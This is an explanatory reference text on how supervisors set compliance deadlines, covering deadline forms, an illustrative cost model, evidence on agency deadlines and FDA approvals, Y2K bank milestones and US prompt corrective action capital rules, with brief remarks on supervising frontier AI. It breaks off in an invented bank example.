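# How supervisors set compliance deadlines for fast-moving technology, from Y2K to frontier AI

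## What a compliance deadline consists of and how its length is chosen

A compliance deadline is the date by which a firm must meet a requirement that a public authority has imposed. A bank might get eighteen months to hold more capital, a factory two years to fit a filter, and a software supplier fourteen days to repair a flaw. Firms need this time to hire people, buy or build systems, test them, and switch over without breaking what already runs. The risk behind the requirement remains while they do this, and in much of regulation it stays about the same size. A risk from a fast-moving technology may grow a good deal or change in kind before the deadline, but the authority still has to choose a date.

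The authority is often a supervisor, a public body that continuously oversees firms and can demand changes from them. The standard example is the supervisory arm of a central bank, whose staff read a bank's returns, question its managers, inspect its systems, and come back the following year. Legislatures have no such routine contact with the firms they regulate, and courts deal with a firm only when somebody brings a case. Most of the evidence on how to set deadlines for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) comes from finance, because bank supervisors have set and enforced many deadlines.

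### Rules, expectations and requests for plans

Supervisors can demand the same change with very different legal force. A binding rule is law, so a firm that breaks it is liable to a penalty even if no harm followed. Rules are slow to make. In the United States, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its final choice. It must then wait at least thirty days after publishing the rule before it takes effect (Congressional Research Service, 2016). This minimum is meant to give notice and isn't based on how long the work takes.

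A supervisory expectation is a published statement of how the supervisor thinks firms should meet their existing duties, such as a general duty to manage risk prudently. Departing from it does not in itself break the law, but the firm will have to justify the departure to its examiners, who may treat it as evidence that the firm is failing in the underlying duty. Supervisors can issue and revise an expectation quickly, so its date is easier to dispute.

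In a request for a plan, the supervisor asks the firm to say, by a set date, how and when it will comply. If the supervisor makes the request under a legal power to demand information, the firm must reply, though it chooses what goes into the plan. This instrument gives the least protection of the group, because a plan doesn't itself stop attacks or absorb losses. It is still useful when nobody knows how long the work will take, because the firms' answers are the best available estimate. It also gives the supervisor dates that the firms proposed themselves.

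### The parts of a deadline

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) defines a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it, so a date without a penalty is not a deadline. It helps to break compliance deadlines down further, because "twelve months to comply" can describe obligations with little in common.

The clock may start with the publication of a rule, its entry into force, a letter to one firm, or an outside event that somebody has to notice, such as the discovery of a software flaw. A large firm that followed the consultation may have begun work a year before the formal start, while a small one hears of the rule only when it is published.

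A compliance deadline also specifies what the firm must deliver by that date. Suppose a supervisor wants banks to be able to run payments from a second site. It could require a plan for the site, the site itself, or the results of a weekend in which the bank actually ran its payments from there. A bank might produce the plan in two months but need two years to produce the results. If the supervisor requires only the site, the bank can comply without testing the machines in it.

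Who may extend a deadline matters well before the date arrives, because firms that expect a postponement have a reason to wait for it. A supervisor can usually move a date that it set itself. If a statute sets the date, the legislature may have to act. Courts sometimes give extra time too, at least to government agencies. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) describes a 1974 decision in which a US appeals court named two grounds for extra time: that meeting the date would unduly jeopardise other essential programmes, or that compliance was technologically impossible. But supervisors also want firms to believe their deadlines, and extending one date easily gives firms a reason to doubt the next.

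The last part of a deadline is the consequence of missing it. For a firm, this can range from a stern letter to fines, limits on new business or the loss of its licence. Most research on consequences concerns deadlines that the US Congress sets for agencies. The harshest consequence there is the "hammer", a penalty that takes effect automatically. A 1990 food-labelling law provided that if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not issued final rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become binding. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to regulate them in time. That penalty would have fallen on waste firms, which had no control over the EPA's timetable. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reports that hammers appear to speed agencies up, but it also cites a case study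 in which they led an agency to neglect other duties, hand decisions to junior staff and leave arguably too little time for some of the science.

### The forms that deadlines take

The table defines the main forms of deadline and then three spans of time that matter in choosing between them. All the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | A calendar date by which firms must meet a duty, whatever the technology does in the meantime | Banks must encrypt all their backups by 30 June 2029. |
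| Milestone | An intermediate dated step on the way to a final deadline | Banks must list their unencrypted backups by 30 June 2028. |
| Per-event clock | A set number of hours or days that starts anew with each event | Hospitals must repair each listed software flaw within ten days of its listing. |
| Capability trigger | A rule that starts a duty when a technology can do a specified thing, or crosses a measure that stands in for this | Drone makers must fit tracking beacons once any drone on sale can fly 100 km. |
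| Readiness trigger | A rule that starts a duty when the means of complying, such as technical standards, exist | Carmakers must fit a new alarm from nine months after the standards body publishes a test for it. |
| Long-stop date | The latest date on which a duty starts if nothing has set off its trigger | The alarm duty starts on 1 January 2031 even if no test exists. |
| Lead time | The time firms need to comply once they know what the authority requires | A lender needs seven months to replace its login system. |
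| Detection lag | The time between the crossing of a threshold and the moment the supervisor or firm establishes it | A drone first flies 100 km in March and the regulator confirms it in July: four months. |
| Exposure time | The time during which the risk is present and the protection is not | Thieves learn to copy a car key in May and the repair arrives in November: six months. |

Authorities can combine these forms, for instance by adding a long-stop date to a readiness trigger so that a slow standards body cannot postpone a duty indefinitely. Under a capability trigger, if the risk arrives with the capability and firms start work only when the supervisor confirms the capability, the exposure time is at least the detection lag plus the lead time. In the drone example, where makers need eight months to fit beacons, the risk would go uncovered for a year, including the detection lag.

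### Exposure against haste

A longer deadline leaves the risk unaddressed for longer, but a shorter one creates other problems. Engineers who rush to replace a bank's login system skip tests, and customers get locked out. If every firm in a sector has the same short deadline, they compete for the same few contractors and make risky changes in the same weeks, so their outages coincide. A firm that cannot finish the work in time can also nearly always produce a document about it. The supervisor then receives compliance only on paper, which may be worse than an honest delay because everyone stops worrying about the risk.

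A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is this reference's own, meant as an illustration, and rests on no data. Let the deadline be T months away. Exposure costs 1 unit a month at the start, and this monthly cost doubles every d months as the technology improves. Haste costs 144/T units in total, so halving the time doubles the cost of rushing. Adding up the exposure over the whole period gives

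Total cost = (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1) + 144/T

Moving the deadline back slightly adds exposure at the rate 2^(T/d) and saves haste at the rate 144/T². The best deadline is the one at which these are equal:

2^(T/d) = 144/T²

If the risk is static, the left-hand side is 1 and T is 12 months. The number 144 was chosen to give this round answer. The table gives the results for growing risks and shows how much worse it is to leave the deadline at 12 months.

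| Growth of the risk | Best deadline | Total cost at the best deadline | Total cost at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 | 24 |
| Doubles every 6 months | about 7.7 months | about 31 | about 38 |
| Doubles every 3 months | 6 months | about 37 | about 77 |

When the risk's doubling time falls from six months to three, the best deadline shortens only from 7.7 months to 6, because each further month cut from the schedule adds more loss from haste than the one before. Underestimating the growth rate is also worse than overestimating it. A supervisor who allows 12 months for a risk that doubles every three months incurs about twice the minimum loss. One who allows six months for a risk that turns out to be static incurs a loss of 30 units instead of 24. This difference depends on the numbers chosen, and would be smaller if haste were weighted more heavily.

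The time a supervisor takes to write the rule also affects the best deadline. Suppose the risk doubles every three months and the supervisor spends six months writing the rule. Exposure is then 4 units a month when the clock starts, and the best deadline falls to just under four months. The supervisor's delay therefore leaves firms with a more rushed schedule.

In the model, all the protection arrives on the last day, whereas in practice some firms finish early and others complete only part of the work. The model also makes haste steadily more expensive, but real projects have a minimum lead time, and pressure to finish any sooner produces only paperwork. It leaves out requirements that go out of date while firms are still working on them, and tools that shorten the work as the technology advances. It treats the growth rate as known and the risk as already present, though for some technologies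 the arrival date is uncertain.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the general difficulty "the pacing problem". In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it as one in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The fullest early treatment is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection of essays edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In its introduction, Andrew Askland observes that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is already moving away from the concepts in the rules.

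The problem has two sources, which call for different remedies. One is that legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change. The timetable in the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act is a good example. Congress set a schedule of increasingly demanding duties for areas with too much ozone, based on how far each area exceeded the standard at the time, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the EPA to review that standard every five years. In 1997, although the technology had not changed, the EPA changed both the level of the standard and the way it was measured. The schedule no longer made sense, and long litigation followed.

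The other source is that law-making has slowed, because agencies must produce more analysis for their rules to survive a challenge in court. Scholars dispute how general this slowdown is, and it affects some instruments much less than others. A supervisor can issue an expectation in weeks, and a per-event clock, once in place, needs no new law for each event.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know which changes it will need. By the time its harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Speed alone cannot solve this, because a regulator who acts earlier knows less. Early deadlines therefore tend to come with vague requirements, while precise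 requirements tend to come when firms have the most to rebuild. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that remain easy to correct. Milestones fit that advice fairly well, provided that somebody is willing to revise the later ones.

### What happens when agencies face deadlines

The best-known data on how people respond to deadlines come from *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell's study of rulemaking by US federal agencies. Citing their work, Wu reports that about eight per cent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Deadlines sped rules up by around 100 days on average, though the effect was modest for many agencies. Agencies completed their actions a mean of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days for significant actions, so the average delay was much longer than the time saved.

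Other counts also show that lateness is normal. An official audit that Wu cites found that the EPA missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act, or 76 per cent. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis of 2008, called for more than 400 rules, and agencies had written 224 of them by May 2023, nearly thirteen years after its passage. Atherley, in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), assembled more than 4,320 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014, about 2,700 with usable records. Agencies met between 46 and 51 per cent, although Atherley counted generously, accepting interim rules as final ones. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, point out that agencies never issue some of the rules Congress demands.

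Agencies miss statutory deadlines partly because of how the dates are set. According to the Congressional Research Service, a rulemaking takes one to two years on average, and many statutory deadlines allow 12 to 24 months. That leaves little room for a hard case. Legislators also know less than the agency about how long the work will take. Enforcement matters too. Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80 per cent of court-set deadlines, but the comparison with statutory deadlines is only suggestive, because judges set dates later in the process, often for rules already half written, and can ask the agency what is feasible.

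It is harder to establish whether rushed decisions are worse, because that requires a measure of quality that becomes available only after the decision. Drug approval provides one. From 1992 the FDA had to review nine in ten new drug applications by a target date or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in industry fees. The target was six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for the rest. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and found that approvals began to cluster just before the target date. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had fallen to just over a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

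They then tracked drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 after they went on sale. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suspect that the damage occurs at the end of a review, when staff should be settling the label and the risk-management plan. The study is observational, and drugs that reach the last two months may differ from others in ways it didn't control for. An earlier article on the same subject had already led to debate with FDA officials. The figures also don't prove that the deadlines were a mistake, because patients benefit from earlier access to drugs that work.

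Some support comes from a setting with no formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020), found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before national holidays. The drugs approved in those surges went on to have significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. A regulator's wish to finish work before a holiday can apparently produce the same pattern.

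The evidence is thinner for written rules. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews research in which EPA analyses scored better when the agency had more time to prepare them, and in which the White House office that checks draft rules spent less time on those with deadlines. Courts have also let agencies skip public comment where a deadline was very tight and the statute complicated, although public participation can improve the quality of rules, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

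These studies concern agencies, whereas a supervisor's deadline applies to firms, which pay their own fines and face competitors who may be ahead of them. The incentive that Carpenter and colleagues describe should still apply, because anyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while poor work comes to light slowly, if at all. A bank with a June deadline and an untested control in May therefore has good reason to call the control finished. The supervisor can weaken that incentive by making test results due instead of the control, but must then allow time to run the tests and fix any problems they reveal.

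## Year 2000: milestones counted back from a date nobody could move

Many computer programs written in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, and banks still ran much of that code thirty years later. Such a program could read 00 as 1900. For a loan made in 1997 and due in 2002, it would subtract 97 from 02 and get a term of minus 95 years. It might then stop, or it might go on to calculate interest using that term. A bank also couldn't protect itself just by repairing its own code. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* pointed out that bad data from an unrepaired system could corrupt a repaired one.

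In the model in the previous section, exposure does some harm every month from the start. The Year 2000 problem, unusually for a risk that supervisors face, would do almost no harm until 1 January 2000, after which it might do a great deal. A bank therefore gained little by finishing its repairs in 1997 instead of early 1999, but it could lose a lot by finishing in February 2000. No authority could extend the deadline, so US bank regulators could only choose how to divide up the time before it.

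### From an alert to five milestones

Five federal agencies shared supervision of American banks, thrifts (savings institutions) and credit unions. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees banks with a national charter, had the largest shares. The agencies issued their Year 2000 instructions through a joint council, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), so every institution worked to the same dates.

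The council first alerted the industry in June 1996, when it recommended that institutions assess their risks and plan a strategy. In a May 1997 statement, FFIEC (1997) divided the work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation (testing) and implementation. It asked institutions to list their core computer functions and set priorities by 30 September 1997. By 31 December 1998, they were to have largely finished reprogramming and have testing of their mission-critical systems well under way. The council also gave examiners a questionnaire about institutions' plans, and the agencies used the answers to decide which ones to examine first.

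After the September 1997 date, the Office of Thrift Supervision (1999) found incomplete or unsatisfactory plans, or some other cause for concern, at about 15 per cent of thrifts. By August 1998, the share of thrifts falling short had dropped to 6 per cent.

Eleven months later, the FFIEC's *Guidance Concerning Testing for Year 2000 Readiness*, dated 10 April 1998, gave detailed instructions on testing and set five milestones. A system counted as mission-critical if a core business activity could not continue without it.

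| Date | What the council expected by then |
|---|---|
| 30 June 1998 | Institutions have written testing strategies and plans. |
| 1 September 1998 | Service providers, and institutions that process their own data, have begun testing their internal mission-critical systems. |
| 31 December 1998 | Those internal tests are substantially complete, and service providers are ready to test with their customers. |
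| 31 March 1999 | Institutions that rely on service providers have substantially completed their tests, and tests with other outside parties have begun. |
| 30 June 1999 | All tests of mission-critical systems are complete, and the repaired systems are substantially in use. |

The last milestone left six months before the year 2000. In *Year 2000 progress*, Kelley (1999) told Congress on behalf of the Federal Reserve that this time was for completing leftover tasks, finishing the less important systems, and monitoring the repaired ones in actual use. Many institutions also restricted changes to their systems in the second half of 1999 to avoid introducing new errors into code that had already passed its tests.

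This is why the regulators opposed a proposal in Congress to give banks more time by moving the New Year holiday to Monday, 3 January 2000. Banks would have lost time because they would have had to reprogram their computers for the new holiday and retest systems they had just finished. Supporters of an extra holiday had themselves said that governments must decide by the first quarter of 1998, and the proposal came a year after that.

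### Why testing and service providers set the order

The council estimated that testing would take 50 to 60 per cent of the time, money and staff institutions needed to prepare. The fault was simple, but it could be in almost any program that handled a date, and each repair could break something else. The guidance therefore described several kinds of test. A unit test checked one application, and an integrated test checked several working together. In a regression test, engineers compared the repaired system with the original to catch errors the repair had introduced. In a future-date test, they ran the system as if the new year had already come.

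The council listed thirteen dates for banks to test where they applied. They included 9 September 1999, because many programs read a row of nines as the end of the input; 10 January 2000, the first date of the new year that needed seven digits; and 29 February 2000, because 2000 was a leap year. Banks had to run these tests away from their live systems, on spare machines or a separate part of their existing ones.

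The estimate also shows how late the guidance was. The milestones allowed ten months for testing, from September 1998 to June 1999. If testing takes 50 to 60 per cent of a project, the whole project takes 17 to 20 months, so a bank aiming to finish by 30 June 1999 had to start between November 1997 and early February 1998. A bank that waited for the April 1998 guidance was already behind. This arithmetic is rough, because the phases overlapped and banks had already been told to begin in the May 1997 statement. Still, American Banker's *Year-2000 Exam Council Sets Summer Deadlines for Testing* reported a similar complaint from Jack Brock, a GAO official, who said the regulators' guidance was a year late.

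Banks needed a later deadline than their service providers. Tanoue (1999), testifying to Congress as chairman of the FDIC in *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector*, said that virtually all banks and savings associations bought at least some of their data processing from outside companies. Cloud computing has since deepened that dependence. A bank could not test a service until its provider had repaired it, and under a single deadline a provider could have finished on the last day and left its customers no time for testing. The council therefore asked providers to be ready by the end of 1998 and gave the banks that relied on them three more months.

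A provider with hundreds of customers could hardly run a full set of tests with each. The council preferred full testing but accepted "proxy tests", in which the provider tested with a representative sample of institutions on the same platform and shared the results with the rest. Each bank still had to judge whether it could rely on those results, and to test its own connections to the provider. From June 1998, the Federal Reserve, which runs payment systems that most banks use, let institutions send it transactions with future dates. More than 8,000 had done so by April 1999.

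The agencies also assessed 256 service providers and software vendors, contacted each of them every three months, and sent the reports to the client banks. A bank could therefore learn of a supplier's problems from the agencies, not just from the supplier. When an examination found serious problems, the agencies could negotiate readiness deadlines with the company. The FDIC (1999) announced one such agreement with First Data, a large payment processor.

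Banks also had to plan for the repair not being finished in time. Where work on a mission-critical system was incomplete, the council expected a written fallback plan with "trigger dates" for starting it, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Frequently Asked Year 2000 Questions on Contingency Planning* (1998). For example, if moving to another supplier takes five months and the bank wants the new system running by the end of October, it must give up on the old supplier by the end of May. The bank sets that date before it receives another optimistic progress report from the supplier.

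### Ratings, visits and orders

The milestones began as supervisory expectations, and examiners gave each institution one of three ratings. "Satisfactory" meant that the bank had met or nearly met its own project plan, its weaknesses were minor, and its directors understood the risk and had supplied the resources. A bank could receive "Needs Improvement" if examiners did not expect it to meet every testing deadline on time or shortly after, or if it had not finished checking whether its main customers were ready. "Unsatisfactory" meant that the bank was seriously behind its own schedule and its board did not understand the problem.

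Tanoue said the milestones were "not the sole factor" in a rating. Examiners also weighed the bank's resources, the competence of its managers and the overall effectiveness of the project, so they could distinguish a well-run bank that was waiting two weeks for a supplier from one that had met every date so far but was about to run out of programmers.

From April 1999, FDIC examiners visited or telephoned banks rated satisfactory at least every 90 days. They visited all other banks in person every 90 days and followed up by telephone within 45 days. The Federal Reserve gave a bank rated below satisfactory 30 days to file a corrective plan, then put it on a watch list and monitored it monthly.

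In October 1998 the four agencies that supervised banks and thrifts issued guidelines that gave the dates more legal force. The OCC's *Year 2000 Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1998) passed them on to national banks. The agencies invoked a good-cause exception to the usual public comment and thirty-day wait, so the guidelines took effect on the day of publication. Institutions now had to substantially complete internal testing by the end of 1998 and testing with outside suppliers by the end of March 1999.

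An agency could demand a compliance plan from a bank that fell short, and the bank normally had 30 days to supply it. If the bank failed to produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, the agency could issue an order enforceable in federal court without a prior administrative hearing. Breaking the order could bring fines. The agencies chose guidelines over a regulation because, under the statute, a regulation would have obliged them to demand a plan from every bank that broke it, whereas guidelines let them decide case by case. A bank therefore faced much heavier consequences for ignoring a demand to fix its problems than for being late.

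By 31 March 1999 the FDIC had completed 552 corrective actions. Most were mild. The banks' own boards adopted 379 of them as resolutions, and 141 were memoranda of understanding with the FDIC. The FDIC had also asked for 22 plans under the new guidelines and issued ten formal cease-and-desist orders. By then, 488 of the 552 institutions, or 88 per cent, were rated satisfactory. It is hard to say how much of the improvement the FDIC caused. Some of the 488 would surely have caught up anyway, because their directors knew that a bank that could not tell its depositors in January 2000 what they owned would not stay in business long.

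Of the 5,867 institutions that the FDIC supervised, examiners rated 5,709 (97.3 per cent) satisfactory on the same date, 144 in need of improvement and 14 unsatisfactory. On 2 August 1999 the agencies announced, in FFIEC's *Regulators Report That 99% of All Federally Insured Financial Institutions are Prepared* (1999), that 99 per cent of federally insured institutions had finished testing their critical systems. According to American Banker's *Only Five Banks Left in Federal Regulators' Year-2000 Doghouse*, the number of banks and thrifts rated below satisfactory fell from 1,046 at the end of May 1998 to five in late 1999. Those five were small, and most had received their ratings for problems such as poor documentation.

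### A third of the banks late, by another count

Early in 1999 newspapers reported the results of a survey by Weiss Ratings, a Florida company that sells safety grades for banks and insurers. Of the 909 banks and savings institutions that answered, 32 per cent admitted missing the 31 December 1998 milestone for repairing and testing their internal mission-critical systems, according to Providence Business News' *High-Tech News Briefs*. Regulators said at the time that only 4 per cent of institutions fell below satisfactory. Martin Weiss, the company's chairman, accused the regulators of using outdated information or "simply sugar-coating the truth".

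The survey was voluntary, which would normally bias the results in the banks' favour. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Banks Appear to be Getting a Grip on Y2K* (1998) quoted a comment on an earlier voluntary survey that better-prepared institutions probably came forward more readily. If the same held here, the true share of late banks was above 32 per cent. Hawke (1999), the head of the OCC, made the opposite objection in his reply to Congress, contrasting a "short and limited survey" with a more extensive one by another rating firm, which had found banking well ahead of every other American industry.

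Yet Hawke's figures are close to Weiss's. About 25 per cent of national banks had not finished testing their internally developed mission-critical systems by 31 December 1998. Some of them may still have met the milestone, which required only that tests be "substantially complete". Nobody could tell how many, because neither the OCC nor the council had defined the phrase. The OCC defined it only as the June 1999 date approached, when it told its examiners that a bank was substantially complete if it finished everything within two weeks of the deadline.

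The survey and the ratings were compatible, because a bank could miss the date, expect to finish in February and still deserve "Satisfactory" under the examiners' definition. By the end of March, 95 per cent of national banks had finished their internal testing, and only 58 still fell short of the December milestone. Hawke believed that about a quarter of national banks had missed the next date, the 31 March target for testing with outside providers, and he expected most to catch up within weeks. He gave ordinary reasons, such as clashes with a supplier's schedule, staffing problems and unplanned extra tests.

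According to American Banker's *Testing Lag Causes Slight Drop In Year-2000 Readiness Grades*, the share of national banks with more than $1 billion in assets that needed improvement rose from 8 to 12 per cent in the first quarter of 1999, while the share among smaller ones was less than 3 per cent. Delay at a large bank matters more than delay at a village savings bank, but a percentage of institutions counts them equally.

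Weiss's complaint had more force as a criticism of how the regulators talked. Depositors who heard that 97 per cent of banks were satisfactory could easily assume that those banks were on time. Congressmen raised similar doubts at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *Finalizing Bank Preparedness for the Year 2000* (1999). The committee's chairman, Jim Leach, spoke of the "elusive definition of satisfactory", and John LaFalce complained that agencies applied key terms differently. The testimony that day tended to support LaFalce. Kelley said that the milestones, including the June one, were "not hard and fast deadlines" and that some testing might run past them. Hawke, however, had told OCC examiners to mark down any bank that missed the June date, with few exceptions.

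The looser approach is defensible at the interim dates. A milestone helps a supervisor find the firms that are behind while there is still time to help them. If regulators had penalized every late bank in December 1998, more banks would have claimed their tests were finished, and the regulators would have lost the information the date was meant to provide. The practice would have been easier to defend if the council had said in April 1998 how much delay it would accept.

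### The rollover, and whether the work was necessary

The date change caused little trouble. No insured American bank failed because of it, and most faults were local. A ground station that processed images from US spy satellites stopped working for several hours. In Britain, thousands of card terminals in shops refused payments in the last days of December because their software checked dates a few days ahead. A fault in a hospital computer in Sheffield did lasting harm. It miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results before staff found the error months later.

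US banks had spent more than $8 billion on the problem by one estimate, and people soon asked what the spending had achieved. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had followed the preparations, subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". Sceptics pointed out that places that had prepared much less had also avoided a crisis.

Some of the feared failures did not happen. Before the event, Hawke had named parts of Latin America, Asia and Eastern Europe as the greatest international concern. Medearis (2000), in *Rating agency finds Baltic banks pest free*, reported that Thomson Financial BankWatch, a firm of bank analysts, had surveyed about 60 banks after the rollover and found few problems in Eastern Europe. In the United States, 28 per cent of small businesses in a 1999 survey planned to do nothing about the date change, according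 to InvestmentNews' *Y2KWISE, DOUGH IS BETTER THAN DOCS*, but no wave of small-business failures followed.

But even the countries that did less had done some work. Kelley told Congress that all 100 supervisors that replied to a survey by international supervisors in late 1998 had contacted their banks about the problem, and that most had started supervisory programmes. Richer countries sent technical help. Late starters could also buy software that vendors had already repaired for earlier customers, so some of the American spending probably protected banks that never paid for it. And many East European banks were young, with less old code to repair than a large American bank that had been automating since the 1960s. A survey of 60 banks in the first weeks of January cannot separate these explanations, and banks do not always report their own errors candidly.

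The tests that American banks ran before the date are better evidence, since they show what would have gone wrong. They found faults, most of which, Hawke reported, banks fixed quickly because they were neither substantive nor complex. One bank could have fixed one such fault just as quickly in January, but repairs could have been harder if thousands of banks had found their faults in the same week, competed for the same programmers and sent one another bad data while customers queued to withdraw cash. The Federal Reserve built up its stock of banknotes in case of such withdrawals.

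The comparisons are evidence against the wilder predictions, and they suggest that firms could have left many minor systems alone and repaired whatever broke. They are much weaker evidence that a large bank could safely have skipped the work on its payments or deposit accounts. The council's milestones covered only mission-critical systems, so they required relatively little of the spending that now looks most doubtful. It is harder to know whether banks would have done the essential work without milestones. They were ahead of other industries, but they also had more money and more to lose.

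### What the regulators knew that AI supervisors do not

The council could count back from 1 January 2000 because everyone knew when the hazard would arrive. Nobody can predict the day an AI system will first be able to do a particular dangerous thing, so a supervisor who counts back from a forecast may set a deadline that doesn't leave the intended six-month cushion.

The fault was also known. Programs misread the year, and a corrected program stayed correct until somebody changed it again. A bank defending itself against attackers who use AI has no such assurance, because the attackers can adapt. A control that stops this year's tools may not stop next year's, and the weakness that matters may be one that nobody has identified yet.

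Finally, banks could test whether their Year 2000 fixes worked. An engineer could set a spare computer's clock to the last minutes of 1999, let it run past midnight, and check that the balances were correct. Testers of an AI model can show that it failed at the harmful tasks they tried, but a user with better tools or more persistence may still get it to succeed. A supervisor of AI who copied the milestone for completed tests would first have to decide which tests count, and might have to change them before the deadline.

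## Bank capital rules: obligations that start when a ratio falls

A bank's troubles, unlike the Year 2000 problem, have no date known in advance, so the US Congress tied deadlines for weak banks to their capital ratios, which banks already reported every quarter. When a bank's ratios fall below set levels, the bank and its supervisor must each take certain actions within a set number of days. This system, called prompt corrective action, was created by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. It is the main test of duties triggered by a threshold in prudential supervision, the branch of regulation that tries to keep financial firms solvent.

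Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid everyone it owed. A bank with $100 million of loans and $94 million of deposits has $6 million of capital. If $5 million of the loans go bad, the owners bear the loss and depositors still get all their money. If $10 million go bad, the bank can't repay its depositors in full, and the FDIC's Deposit Insurance Fund must cover the shortfall on insured deposits.

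### Why Congress limited the choice to wait

At the start of the 1980s, American savings institutions held long-term mortgages at low fixed interest rates. When rates rose, many had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned, and they were insolvent on any realistic valuation. Supervisors let many of them stay open, hoping they would recover, a practice known as supervisory forbearance. Forbearance was expensive because the owners of an institution with no capital have nothing more to lose. They can make risky loans, keep the profit if the loans succeed and leave the loss to the insurance fund if they fail. Insured depositors have little reason to stop them by withdrawing their money. According to LegiStorm's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a summary of a GAO report, the bank and thrift crisis cost the insurance funds more than $125 billion.

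Even a diligent, honest supervisor can wait too long to close a troubled bank. Closing it brings a certain loss and angry owners now. The bank might recover if the supervisor waits, and if it doesn't, a successor may have to deal with the result. Congress therefore set deadlines for supervisors as well as banks. The statute, as published on govinfo, aims to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund.

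A companion provision covered matters other than capital and became the legal basis for the Year 2000 guidelines of 1998. Congress first wanted numerical standards for matters such as loan quality too. In 1994 it gave the regulators wide discretion instead, and they made little use of the power, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). As a result, only a fall in capital triggered obligations automatically.

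### The categories and their clocks

The table gives the ratios in force for national banks in June 2026, from eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the online text of the OCC's regulation. The first three ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets, which count safe government bonds for little and ordinary business loans in full. Common equity tier 1, the strictest definition of capital, is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as long-term debt that ranks behind depositors. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with all assets, without weighting them by risk.

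| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
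| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet the thresholds for all four ratios to qualify for either of the top two categories, and falling short on any one is enough to put it in a lower category.

An undercapitalised bank must normally file a capital restoration plan within 45 days, and its supervisor should decide on the plan within another 60. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, and it generally cannot open branches, buy companies or enter new lines of business. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets. The law sets no date for restoring the capital itself. The bank proposes yearly targets in its plan, and the supervisor must judge whether they are realistic. If the bank does not file an acceptable plan in time, it faces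 the rules for the next category down.

When a bank is significantly undercapitalised, the supervisor must take at least one measure from a list that includes making the bank sell shares or merge, capping the interest it pays on deposits and dismissing its directors. The bank cannot pay its senior executives bonuses without the supervisor's approval.

Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank to sell or wind it up, or a conservator, who runs it. The supervisor may do something else only with the FDIC's agreement and a written explanation of why that would work better, and this permission lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. Regardless of any renewal, the supervisor must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the calendar quarter beginning 270 days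 after it entered the category. The only exception is a bank that meets several conditions, including positive net worth, and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

These deadlines run from when the bank has notice of its category. The regulation treats the due date of the bank's quarterly report as notice, so filing late doesn't give the bank more time. The bank must also tell its supervisor within 15 days of any event that would lower its category.

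Suppose an invented bank, Alder County Bank, has assets of about $1 billion throughout, and its leverage ratio is always its weakest.

| Date | What happens at Alder County Bank |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | Several property developers stop repaying their loans, which the bank still records at close to full value. |
| 31 December 2026 | Capital is $56 million, a ratio of 5.6%. The bank is well capitalised. |
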